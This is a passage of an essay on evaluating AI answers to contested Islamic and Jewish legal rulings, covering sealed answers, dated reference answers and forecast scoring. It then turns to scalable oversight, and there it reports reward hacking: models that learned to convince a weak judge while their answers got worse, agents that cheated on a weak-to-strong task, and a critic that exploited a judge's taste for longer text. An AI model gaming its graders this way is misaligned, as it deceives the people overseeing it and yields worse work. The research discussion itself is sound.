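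UQ's method fits mathematics better than religious law. A valid proof answers a mathematical question, but two muftis who reason carefully may reach opposite rulings. UQ's filter for objective answers would therefore exclude many questions that a religious test needs. A question that has gone unanswered on Stack Exchange for two years is likely to be hard, but a religious question may have gone unanswered because nobody needed to ask it.

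Software validators could still save the muftis some time by checking each citation against a library of legal texts and rejecting answers that cite books that don't exist. This is safer than asking another model whether the citation looks right. The muftis would then judge the reasoning in the remaining answers.

### Jurists who refuse invented cases

Some muftis may decline to grade an invented case because they think jurists should not rule on what has not happened. Early Muslims disagreed about this, and *İmâm Mâlik’in Hukuk Düşüncesinde Farazî Fıkıh* (Kılıç, 2020), a study of Malik and hypothetical law, collects reports on both sides. Umar, the second caliph, is said to have cursed people who asked about events that had not happened. Zayd ibn Thabit, a companion of the Prophet, asked whether a case had really happened and answered only if it had.

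In Iraq, Abu Hanifa and his students invented thousands of cases. When a scholar named Qatada objected to one, Abu Hanifa replied that they prepared for trouble before it came so that they would know how to deal with it.

Malik, who taught in Medina, disliked such questions and told one persistent student to go to Iraq if he wanted to ask them. His other students sometimes sent a man to present an invented case to him as real. Another man asked Malik what the punishment was for calling someone a donkey, and Malik said it was flogging. When the man asked about calling someone a horse, Malik replied that this time the man himself would be flogged, and asked whether he had ever heard anyone call a person a horse.

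The two sides were closer than these stories suggest. Kılıç points out that Umar and Malik also argued from imagined cases. He thinks the jurists of Medina objected mainly to impossible cases and to people who used hypotheticals to challenge a hadith. Later Malikis used hypotheticals freely. According to Hanif, Asad ibn al-Furat took books full of Abu Hanifa's questions to Malik's student Ibn al-Qasim and asked him to answer the questions using Malik's doctrine. After revision, the answers became the *Mudawwana*, the main reference work of early Maliki law. A test maker does something similar by giving the same questions to graders from several schools.

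Hanif warns that individual anecdotes about Abu Hanifa are hard to verify, although the spread of the books is easier to trace. Even some Hanafis did not want to discuss hypotheticals. Dawud al-Ta'i, another of Abu Hanifa's students, reportedly answered a younger colleague only when the colleague needed the ruling for his own religious practice. Otherwise he smiled and said he had other things to do. Poskim may find invented cases more familiar, because the Talmud discusses some far-fetched ones, such as whether wheat that fell from the clouds is fit for a Temple offering.

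Most muftis would probably grade an invented case that could easily happen, such as purchases by a dead man's trading program. A test maker should still ask whether they are willing before recruiting them, and should never present an invented case as real, as Malik's students did. He should also record who declines. If the three most cautious of twelve muftis refuse, the other nine may be more willing to permit new things than the school as a whole. He could instead offer questions from a council's mail to the three who refused.

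The grading instructions also have to cover models that decline. A model might answer that the case has not happened and that the user should ask a mufti if it does. A grader who shares Malik's view could pass that answer, while one who shares Abu Hanifa's could fail it as unhelpful.

### Sealed answers and retirement dates

A question stops being new when someone publishes a good answer to it. Test makers can cause this by publishing the expert answers written for the test, because the muftis who write them are recognised authorities and their answers are in effect fatwas. Publishing two answers that disagree turns an unaddressed question into a contested one. Publishing only the question is also risky, because a mufti who reads it may answer it.

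The first round of First Proof delayed this by encrypting the answers. The organisers published them with the ten questions in February 2026 and made them readable about a week later, on 13 February. Nobody could copy the answers in the meantime, and the organisers could not change them after seeing what the models produced. They accepted that they could never reuse the questions.

The organisers had also tested many of the questions on commercial models beforehand. They turned off the setting that lets companies train on conversations, but noted that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, they ran the preliminary tests only on services that stored nothing, so they had to leave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of those tests. They planned a third batch of new problems for August to October 2026.

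A test of religious law could keep the questions and answers private. Each mufti would encrypt his answer and hand it over before the grading began. The test maker would set a retirement date for each question. After that date, he would publish the question with the muftis' answers and stop using it to measure how models handle new questions.

The date matters because other muftis keep ruling on new cases. Suppose each unanswered question has a 5 percent chance each month of receiving a published ruling. Of 40 questions, about 29 would remain unanswered after six months and about 22 after a year. The test maker should repeat the search just before each round of testing and remove any question that an authority has answered. He also has to decide what to do with the grades he gave before the ruling appeared.

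## What happens to a grade when rulings later settle or reverse?

Suppose a model answers in October 2026 that heirs need not honour purchases that a man's trading program made after his death. No authority has ruled on this, so two Hanafi muftis grade only the reasoning and give it 11 out of 12 points. In 2028 a leading seminary rules that the heirs must honour the purchases, and the rest of the school comes to agree over the following decades. Should the model keep its 11 points?

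The grade should stand, because the muftis were marking the model's reasoning. But a user who asks the same question after the school has settled it needs to be told that the heirs must pay. Time-indexed correctness separates the grade for reasoning from the correctness of the verdict. It treats an answer as correct for a school at a given date if the school recognised it then. In 2026 the model's verdict was neither correct nor incorrect, because the school had no position. The seminary's ruling in 2028 did not change that, since it was one seminary's opinion. The verdict became incorrect only when the school recognised the opposite one.

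A test maker can therefore give the same answer three grades:

| Grade | What the grader compares the answer with | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the time | What the school held when the model answered | Someone testing whether the model knew the law of its day |
| Latest position | What the school holds now | A believer deciding what to do |
| Derivation | The school's method and the facts then known | Someone testing how the model handles new questions |

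The same grades work for a named council. "Facts then known" should include facts that a careful scholar could have found out by asking.

When a position changes, the test maker has to find out why. The jurists may now read the law differently, or the known facts or people's customs may have changed. Only a different reading of the law implies that the earlier derivation was wrong, and then only in the later jurists' judgment. An infallibilist would call both derivations correct. If the facts or customs changed, the earlier jurist may have reasoned well to a verdict that nobody holds today.

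### Coffee in Mecca

Sufis in Yemen drank coffee to stay awake for night-time devotions, and it reached Mecca by about 1500. *Brewing Controversy* (2025), a report on research by the historian Reda Asaad Sharif, describes a meeting of scholars in Mecca in 1509. The chief Shafi'i judge permitted coffee and praised it for sharpening alertness in worship. Opponents said it altered the mind, and two witnesses swore it was intoxicating.

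In June 1511 the market inspector, Kha'ir Beg, banned coffee, citing reports that people gathered to drink it as they would in a tavern and pawned their possessions. Officials burned coffee and beat vendors and some customers, and traders stopped bringing it to the city, according to the University of Arizona (2023).

A test maker who stored "prohibited" as the Shafi'i answer on coffee in 1511 would be recording an official's order, not the school's position. The school's chief judge in Mecca had permitted coffee two years earlier, but his fatwa was only one jurist's opinion. The question was still contested, so neither answer was yet correct for the school.

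The sultan in Cairo then issued a decree in which he complained that people drank coffee like wine, mixed intoxicants into it and danced. He added that even water from Zamzam, Mecca's sacred well, would be unlawful if people drank it that way. *Brewing Controversy* quotes the decree as barring people from drinking coffee and from selling it in the markets. Popular Science's *4 times drinking coffee was illegal* gives a different account, in which the sultan banned only public drinking and so undercut Kha'ir Beg. The two accounts would lead to opposite reference answers on whether a Meccan could drink coffee at home.

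*The Jurisprudence of the Prohibition and Permission of Coffee* distinguishes jurists who prohibited coffee because they thought it unlawful in itself, those who objected to something external to it, and those who wanted to block a means to harm. The first ground failed when supporters of coffee had people drink it, talked with them about religious and worldly matters, and found their minds unaffected. Neither coffee nor the law against intoxicants had changed. The jurists who believed the two witnesses had applied a sound rule to a false premise. A grader could fairly take off points for misclassifying coffee, since the experiment was simple to run.

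The other two grounds depended largely on how people drank coffee. Istanbul's first two coffee houses opened in 1554–55, and the city had about 500 by the end of the century (Ota, 2018, *Coffee as a Global Beverage before 1700*). As coffee became an ordinary habit, the comparison with taverns lost force. The sultan's argument about Zamzam still holds, though, and a jurist today would also prohibit coffee mixed with wine.

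Historians disagree about when jurists settled whether coffee was permitted. *Brewing Controversy* describes the debate as practically over by the end of the sixteenth century. *Haram to Halal* (Sweetser and Manning, 2024) argues that jurists kept disputing coffee until the end of the eighteenth, and highlights a treatise that Murtada al-Zabidi wrote in 1758. One treatise doesn't show how many jurists still objected, but it makes 1600 look too early for a firm date. Someone who answered "permitted" in 1700 might have been reporting a settled position or taking a side, so the test maker should record a range of dates for when the question was settled.

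### A permission that lasted a year

According to the Muslim World League's *Islamic Fiqh Council*, the League's academy in Mecca is independent but works within the League. The academy is easy to confuse with the International Islamic Fiqh Academy.

In 1984 this council considered a man with two wives, one of whom had healthy ovaries but could not carry a child. It allowed doctors to fertilise her egg with her husband's sperm and place the embryo in his other wife, if that wife volunteered. The woman who provided the egg would be the child's mother, and the woman who gave birth would be like a foster mother who had nursed it.

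The council withdrew the permission in 1985 after some members pointed out that the second wife might also conceive naturally around the time of the procedure. She could then give birth to twins with different mothers, and nobody would know which child was whose.

Custom had hardly changed in a year, the council could have asked its doctors about the risk in 1984, and the principle that a child's lineage must be known was already old. The council changed its judgment of what that principle required in this case, so by its own later view the first derivation was faulty.

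The three grades can come apart completely here. Suppose a test maker marks three answers from the middle of 1984 against this council's rulings:

| Answer | Position at the time | Latest position | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Permitted", because both wives are married to the father | Correct | Incorrect | Middling, because it overlooks the twins |
| "Not permitted", because nobody could tell the twins apart | Incorrect | Correct | Good |
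| "Not permitted", because of a hadith that the model invented | Incorrect | Correct | Fail |

A test that used only the latest position would give the second and third answers the same mark.

The reason for the withdrawal may no longer apply. Scientists were only beginning to develop DNA profiling in 1985, but a DNA test can now show which woman provided the egg for each twin. If the council restored its permission because of such tests, its 1985 reasoning would still have been sound at the time.

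This history is hard to reconstruct from the documents. An Arabic copy of the council's resolution, posted on IslamOnline, has no date or session number. It refers to five methods of fertilisation outside the body but lists only four, presumably because someone removed the co-wife's case after the withdrawal. The resolution prohibits other surrogacy on the ground that the woman who carries the child is a stranger to the couple. That reason fits a co-wife poorly, since she is married to the same man. A grader with only this copy could not tell that the council had once permitted surrogacy by a co-wife.

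The International Islamic Fiqh Academy keeps better records. Its *Test-Tube Babies (In-Vitro Fertilization)* (1985) is Resolution No. 5 (5/2), from the December session in Jeddah, and its *Test-Tube Babies (In Vitro Fertilization)* (1986) is No. 16 (4/3), from the October session in Amman. The English titles differ only by a hyphen, so a test maker who stored only the title could easily cite the wrong one.

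### Smoking

Moshe Feinstein wrote his first responsum on smoking at Hanukkah 5724, in December 1963. He advised people to avoid smoking because of the danger to health but declined to call it strictly forbidden, for two reasons. The Talmud teaches that God "watches over the simple", which lets people take common risks that most survive unharmed, and many great scholars, past and present, had smoked. The US Surgeon General published his report on smoking and health the next month.

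On 30 June 2006 the Rabbinical Council of America's committee on Jewish law ruled unanimously that smoking is forbidden. The council's paper, *The Prohibition of Smoking in Halacha* (2006), answers Feinstein's first reason by citing authorities who limited divine protection to remote dangers, or to people who don't know better. It also uses a test from Jacob Ettlinger, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, who allowed people to take a long-term risk if it was less than 50 percent likely to harm them.

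Under Ettlinger's test the verdict depends on a statistic. The committee reasoned that about 15 percent of smokers die of lung cancer, which accounts for about 120,000 of the 440,000 deaths that smoking causes in America each year. If the other causes are in proportion, the share of smokers who die from smoking is

15% × 440,000 / 120,000 = 55%

However, the 440,000 deaths include 35,000 from secondhand smoke, and without them the result is just under 51 percent. The committee also cited better evidence than this rough calculation, a 50-year British study which found that smoking kills between half and two thirds of those who start young. But a posek who relied only on Ettlinger would have had to permit smoking if the figure had been 45 percent.

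To avoid accusing Feinstein of a mistake, the committee wrote that he had relied on the best medical knowledge of his time and would now agree with the prohibition. The Rabbinical Council of America's *RCA's Vaad Halacha Bans Use of Tobacco Products* (2006) similarly states that authorities who once permitted smoking would in all likelihood have changed their minds. The Forward's editorial *Choosing Life, and Change* instead praised the rabbis for letting science overturn centuries of settled law.

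The committee's account seems more accurate, because the duty to avoid danger is in the Talmud and the codes, and only the size of the danger was new. Custom had also changed, since more than half of American men smoked in the early to mid 1960s, compared with about a quarter of American adults in 2006. But the committee's disagreement with Feinstein was partly about the law, because it read the rule about divine protection more narrowly than he had. To grade his derivation, a test maker has to separate the changes in fact from the disagreement about law.

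It is harder to say when "permitted" stopped being a reasonable answer. Chaim David Halevy, chief rabbi of Tel Aviv, and Hershel Schachter prohibited smoking in the 1970s, but in 1980 Yosef Shalom Eliashiv, a leading posek in Jerusalem, wrote that the doctors' findings were not yet generally accepted. Eliezer Waldenberg, another Jerusalem posek, ruled against smoking in 1981. Basil Herring, the Rabbinical Council's executive vice president, said of the 2006 ruling, "We should have done it years ago", according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. An answer from 2005 that repeated Feinstein's reasons and ignored forty years of medical research would deserve a low mark for derivation, even though the council had not yet ruled.

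Orthodox Jews outside the Rabbinical Council of America need not follow the 2006 ruling. In *RCA Advocates Communal and Rabbinic Policies to Combat Smoking* (2007), the council complained that many in the community still smoked.

### When Ramadan begins

Better facts do not always produce agreement. Each month of the Islamic calendar begins with the new crescent moon, and a hadith tells Muslims to start and end the Ramadan fast when they see it. Most medieval jurists required a sighting, though a few gave astronomical calculation some role. Al-Subki, the fourteenth-century jurist who distinguished muftis from judges, thought a judge should reject a witness who claimed to have seen the crescent if calculation showed that nobody could have seen it.

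Astronomers can calculate the moon's position years ahead with great accuracy, yet Muslims in the same city sometimes start fasting on different days. Those who favour calculation cite another hadith, in which the Prophet calls his community unlettered people who neither write nor calculate. They infer that he told people to look for the moon because they had no better method. They add that most mosques already set prayer times by calculation instead of watching the sun. Their opponents answer that the sighting itself makes the fast due, however accurate the calculation is. The two sides disagree about the illa, which better astronomy cannot settle.

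A single council can change its position while the wider dispute continues. The Fiqh Council of North America discussed a lunar calendar when it met in Kansas City in September 1992. According to the *Proceedings of the Fiqh Council of North America* (1992), it planned to give interested people astronomical projections for the next seven to ten years while urging Muslims to keep observing the moon. In 2006 it adopted calculation. A test maker can fairly ask what this council held in 1992 or in 2007. If he asks when Ramadan begins "in Islamic law", the best reference answer explains the disagreement, and he may never be able to replace it with a verdict.

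### Forecasting what a council will rule

A test maker who wants a question with a definite answer can ask the model to predict a ruling, such as whether the International Islamic Fiqh Academy will recognise cryptocurrency as wealth by the end of 2030. The model gives a probability, and the test maker waits for the outcome to grade it. The ruling cannot be in the training data, and nobody has to decide whether the academy is right.

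The usual way to mark such a forecast is the squared-error score, also called the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

In July 2006 the Rabbinical Council of America announced that its committee would also consider organ transplantation and the time of death. Suppose a forecaster had given a probability of 0.7 that the council would endorse brain-stem death as the standard by the end of 2010. That would have been a reasonable guess, because Moshe Tendler, who had written the council's form for medical decisions, accepted that standard. But the council ended up taking no official position, so the forecast's squared error would have been 0.49, compared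 with 0.25 for a noncommittal forecast of 0.5.

One failure does not show that 0.7 was a bad estimate. If events like this one happen 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.7 will have an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 0.5. No other probability would give him a lower average, so he has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. But councils rule slowly, and the test maker needs many forecasts before the average means much.

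The question must also cover the case where the council postpones its decision, as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy did in three of its twelve resolutions of May 2025. A model given only this rate, and nothing about the law or the agenda, could have assigned each of the twelve a 0.25 chance of postponement and averaged a score of 0.19. The test maker should therefore compare a model's score with the score it could have earned from the council's past record alone.

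Predicting a council's ruling is a different skill from reasoning well about the law. Popular Science reports that Kha'ir Beg pressured the scholars he gathered in 1511 to support a ban on coffee. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the result without having an opinion on coffee. A good jurist can also forecast badly. Suppose one had foreseen the problem of the twins and given the Muslim World League's council only a 0.1 chance of permitting surrogacy between co-wives in 1984. The council did permit it, so he would have scored 0.81, close to the worst possible, even though the council accepted his argument a year later.

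Forecasts are still useful to some people. An Islamic bank designing a product, for example, may care more about what a council will permit than about who has the best argument. The test maker should report the forecasting score separately and not use it to fill in a missing verdict.

### Keeping dated reference answers

When a ruling changes, the test maker should add a new version of the reference answer and keep the old one. Each version should list a date, the body that ruled, a status and a next review date. The records for the questions above might look like this in October 2026, with suggested review dates.

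| Question | Body and date | Answer | Status | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is coffee lawful? | Chief Shafi'i judge of Mecca, 1509 | Yes | One jurist's fatwa; general acceptance came between about 1600 and 1800 | None |
| May a co-wife carry the embryo? | Muslim World League's council, 1984 | Yes | Withdrawn in 1985 | None |
| May a co-wife carry the embryo? | Muslim World League's council, 1985 | No | Latest known position | After the council's next session |
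| May a Jew smoke? | Moshe Feinstein, December 1963 | Better not, but not strictly forbidden | One posek's responsum, based on the medicine of its time | None |
| May a Jew smoke? | Rabbinical Council of America, June 2006 | No | Latest known position of this council | October 2031 |
| May calculation fix the start of Ramadan? | Fiqh Council of North America, 2006 | Yes | Latest known position of this council; contested elsewhere | October 2027 |
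| Is cryptocurrency wealth? | International Islamic Fiqh Academy, November 2019 | None | Postponed | After the academy's next session |

Old versions need no review because they record what somebody held at the time, but the test maker should correct them if a better document turns up. Contested questions need review more often than settled ones.

If a review finds a new ruling, the test maker re-marks every stored answer against the latest position and leaves the other two grades alone. To do this, he must keep each model's full answer, the date it was given, and the date the model's training data ended. Suppose a model's training data ended in May 2006, and in August 2006 it answered that the Rabbinical Council had not ruled on smoking. The answer was incorrect when the model gave it, but the cause was old information, which a search tool could have fixed, rather than weak legal reasoning.

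Published scores need a version number too. Suppose a model got 80 of 100 questions right in 2026, and councils then reversed four of the rulings it had reported correctly. Its score against the 2027 answers would be 76, although the model had not changed. A newer model that scored 78 against the 2027 answers would look worse than the old model's published 80, even though it would be two points ahead if both were marked against the same version.

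## What do unsettled rulings show about supervising AI beyond expert consensus?

AI developers train their models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. This works less well when nobody can tell whether an answer is right. There may be no one who can check a long mathematical proof. Several people are qualified to judge whether bitcoin is wealth in Hanafi law, but they disagree.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Researchers have mostly studied answers that are hard to check, not answers on which competent people disagree. Still, a mufti who grades a new ruling is in a similar position to someone who rates an AI system's work:

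| | Supervising an AI system | Grading a new ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The instructions or rubric that raters follow | The school's rules for deriving rulings |
| Expert | A human rater, or a weaker AI model | A mufti |
| Verdict | The rater's mark, which can serve as a reward in training | "Permitted" or "prohibited" |
| Later check | A stored answer, or what happens when people rely on the model | The school's eventual position, if it reaches one |

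The last row fits unsettled rulings worst because its stored answer exists before anyone judges, while a school may have no position until its jurists have argued for decades.

### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In their mathematical analogy, a judge with limited time can check solutions to a class of problems called NP, but with two perfect debaters the same judge could handle PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. In their first experiment, AI agents competed to convince a program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

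In a debate over the heirs' bitcoin, one model would argue that they may divide it, another would argue that they may not, and a Hanafi mufti would judge. If one model invented a passage from Ibn Abidin, the other could expose it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) discusses debates that split a hard problem into simpler ones. The mufti could easily decide whether a quotation is accurate and whether people save bitcoin. But he would still have to decide whether custom alone can make something wealth, which is close to the question that divides the seminaries.

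Recent experiments have tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half of their judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser arguing for one assigned side.

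| Study | Judges' accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would be right half the time. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are so small that the nine-point gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. The study by Rahman and colleagues is stronger evidence, with 448 sessions of each kind. In 140 of its sessions, a single adviser argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and only 49 percent of those judges kept the right answer.

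AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. If this holds for religious law, a mufti who checks the references he is given may gain as much from one good objection with a page reference as from a long debate.

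Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority. Those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. But in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The judges were AI models with artificial beliefs, so these results are weak evidence about muftis. Still, they are one more reason to recruit muftis from several seminaries and collect their verdicts before they talk to one another.

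### Helping people who are not experts

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. It uses a model with more knowledge than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then check the answers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version, using stored answers in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a story that they had too little time to read. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Later results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people with extra help in questioning a model did no better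 overall than people who just consulted it.

Students of Hanafi law could question a model about the heirs' bitcoin until they were satisfied with its answer, and muftis would then check it. A Karachi mufti might fail an answer that a Zakariyya mufti passes, so the measured benefit of the model's help would depend on who checked. But both could tell whether the students had caught a false citation or missed an obvious objection. Muftis who can derive new rulings are rare, so it would be useful for students assisted by a model to do some of this checking for them.

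*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who describe the software they want but cannot reliably check what the model builds. In that case the right result is whatever the user intended, but a believer who asks about bitcoin wants to know what religious law requires, which may not be what he hopes to hear.

### Training a strong model on a weak teacher

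In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a model can learn to outperform its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lays out their procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and have it label new questions. They then train a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find the best score it could reach, called the ceiling. They measure success by how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student closes:

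gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on this problem. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on programming, but brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents cheated, for example by having the student always pick the most common answer to a mathematics problem. Anthropic says it chose this problem because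 success has a single objective measure.

A contested ruling has no agreed answer to grade against. Suppose a developer tests a teacher and a student on yes-or-no questions about digital coins, and two seminaries give opposite answers to every question.

| Whose answers count as correct | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi's | 60% | 70% | 90% | 33% |
| Zakariyya's | 40% | 30% | 90% | −20% |

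The same student has closed a third of the gap or fallen further behind, depending on which seminary the developer treats as right.

A developer might instead train the model on settled questions, where the grades are reliable, and hope that the skill carries over to new ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives some reason for caution. In one experiment, a teacher model labeled images unlike those it had learned from, and a student model trained on those labels did worse than the teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. A human teacher who knows only settled law faces a similar change when he grades answers about bitcoin.

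Accuracy on settled questions may not identify the best teacher either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the student's gains partly to differences in what the teacher and student know. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the best teacher for one student may not be the best for another.

### When the experimenter already knows the answer

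Religious law has some advantages for studying oversight. Jurists wrote down their rules of reasoning and many standard objections, so graders can often say which rule an answer broke. Jurists also recorded their disagreements, as al-Wansharisi did with the fatwas on the Tamantit synagogue. Some questions were settled later, so a researcher could give two debaters only what scholars in Mecca knew in 1511 and see whether the debate leads judges to doubt that coffee intoxicates.

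Most experiments on oversight use questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. Elasky and colleagues could test each program automatically, and Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much a method favours telling the truth over deceiving, which requires knowing what is true. These experiments can show whether debate moves judges towards a known truth. But if a mufti changes his mind about bitcoin after a debate, there is no answer key to check whether the debate corrected or misled him.

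The mufti also differs from many judges in these experiments because he can read the sources. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive results for debate come from experiments that hide reference material from the judge. It proposes instead that the models work out their disagreement together. For bitcoin, the most useful result might be a statement both models accept of what they disagree about, since a joint verdict could just mean that one model gave in.

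Researchers can still study bias without an answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study that shares some authors with Carro and colleagues' paper, did so with subjective questions. Models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's persona over the one they had favoured beforehand. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker. A test maker could check for both problems by having the same models argue before muftis from each seminary and then swapping the speaking order. There is also a subtler problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can steer how a judge interprets the evidence even when they say only true things and lead him to the right verdict.

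Using only questions that jurists later settled would also skew a test. *The Judging Game* argues that people tend to settle clear cases before trial, so the verdicts of competent, mostly impartial judges on the remaining cases can look like political bias or coin tosses. Similarly, jurists may settle the easier new questions and leave the harder ones open. The coffee dispute involved a factual mistake that people could correct by drinking coffee, but no such experiment will show whether custom makes bitcoin count as wealth. A method of oversight that works on the coffee question might therefore fail on the bitcoin question.

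Whether a later consensus can serve as an answer key depends partly on one's view of legal truth. A fallibilist thinks there was a right answer all along, so later agreement among careful jurists is some evidence of what it was. For an infallibilist, or a follower of Hart, the question had no single right answer before jurists agreed, and their agreement may have created the school's answer. A judge who had favoured that answer decades earlier would then have predicted the consensus rather than discovered a truth his colleagues had missed. On either view, the question of whether coffee intoxicates already had a right answer in 1511, so researchers testing whether debate corrects mistakes should choose factual disputes like this one.

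### What different rewards teach a model

When developers use graders' marks as rewards in training, the model learns whatever earns high marks, including tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. A critic that argued against each solution made the judge harder to fool.

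| Training | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45 percent of the gap between the first and last rows (2.1 of 4.7 points). It needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text.

Kenton and colleagues could detect these tricks because they had the correct answers, which they did not use in debate training. They list subjective value judgments among the tasks that need such methods, but a developer would have no correct answers for checking those. On contested rulings, a model's rewards could rise because it is getting better at law or because it is getting better at guessing what its graders think. The developer could have muftis from another seminary mark some of the same answers. The model is probably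 arguing better if their marks rise too, and has probably learned the first group's leaning if their marks fall.

Suppose a developer hires seven Hanafi muftis from Karachi, who follow their seminary in ruling that bitcoin is not wealth, and three from Zakariyya, who follow theirs in ruling that it is. The model gets one point if its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen mufti. It scores best by always giving the majority verdict, so training pushes it to answer "not wealth" every time. If seven of the muftis had come from Zakariyya and three from Karachi, the model would have learned to answer "wealth".

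Research on courts suggests that a model could learn much of a grader's leaning from verdicts alone. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), simple models of individual judges' decisions left only 2 to 33 percent of each judge's cases unexplained. But a model that fitted one judge did much worse on other judges' cases.

The developer could instead use the squared-error score to reward the model for forecasting what share of the muftis will say "wealth", or reward it for correctly reporting which authorities have ruled each way and why.

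| What earns the reward | Best answer with 7 Karachi and 3 Zakariyya graders | Best answer with 3 Karachi and 7 Zakariyya graders |
|---|---|---|
| Matching one grader's verdict | "Not wealth" | "Wealth" |
| Forecasting the graders' verdicts | "30 percent will say it is wealth" | "70 percent will say it is wealth" |
| Reporting published rulings | "Karachi says no and Zakariyya says yes" | The same |

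The forecast keeps the minority view but depends on whom the developer hired. A user could also mistake "30 percent" for the probability that bitcoin is wealth. The report of published rulings is the best target for contested questions, because muftis from both seminaries can check it against the same documents. No published experiment seems to have compared the three rewards, so this ranking is a prediction based on the incentives.

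Rewarding a model for reporting scholars' positions might teach it to claim that they disagree about everything, so the training questions should include settled ones, such as the widow's eighth, where claiming a split loses points. Somebody also has to decide which authorities count and update the answers when they issue new rulings. Rewarding individual steps of the derivation would add useful information, but only for steps that both sides can check.

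*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests another approach, in which a model is trained to fit its answers to a written description of the evaluator and is then given a description of an ideal evaluator once it is in use. A developer could state each mufti's seminary during training and later ask the model for either seminary's answer. Describing an ideal Hanafi mufti wouldn't resolve the dispute over bitcoin, because the two seminaries would probably disagree about what the description should say.

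### Disputed questions in ethics and policy

Many policy disputes also mix questions of fact with disagreements about values. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to charge drivers who enter the centre. Traffic counts can later show whether the charge reduced congestion, so debate and outside critics may help people judge the model's prediction. But people could agree on the counts and still disagree about how much extra cost for poorer drivers is acceptable in return for cleaner air. If a developer rewarded the model for giving a verdict on that question, the model would learn the graders' politics. The developer should instead reward it for explaining what each side values and which facts would change each side's mind.

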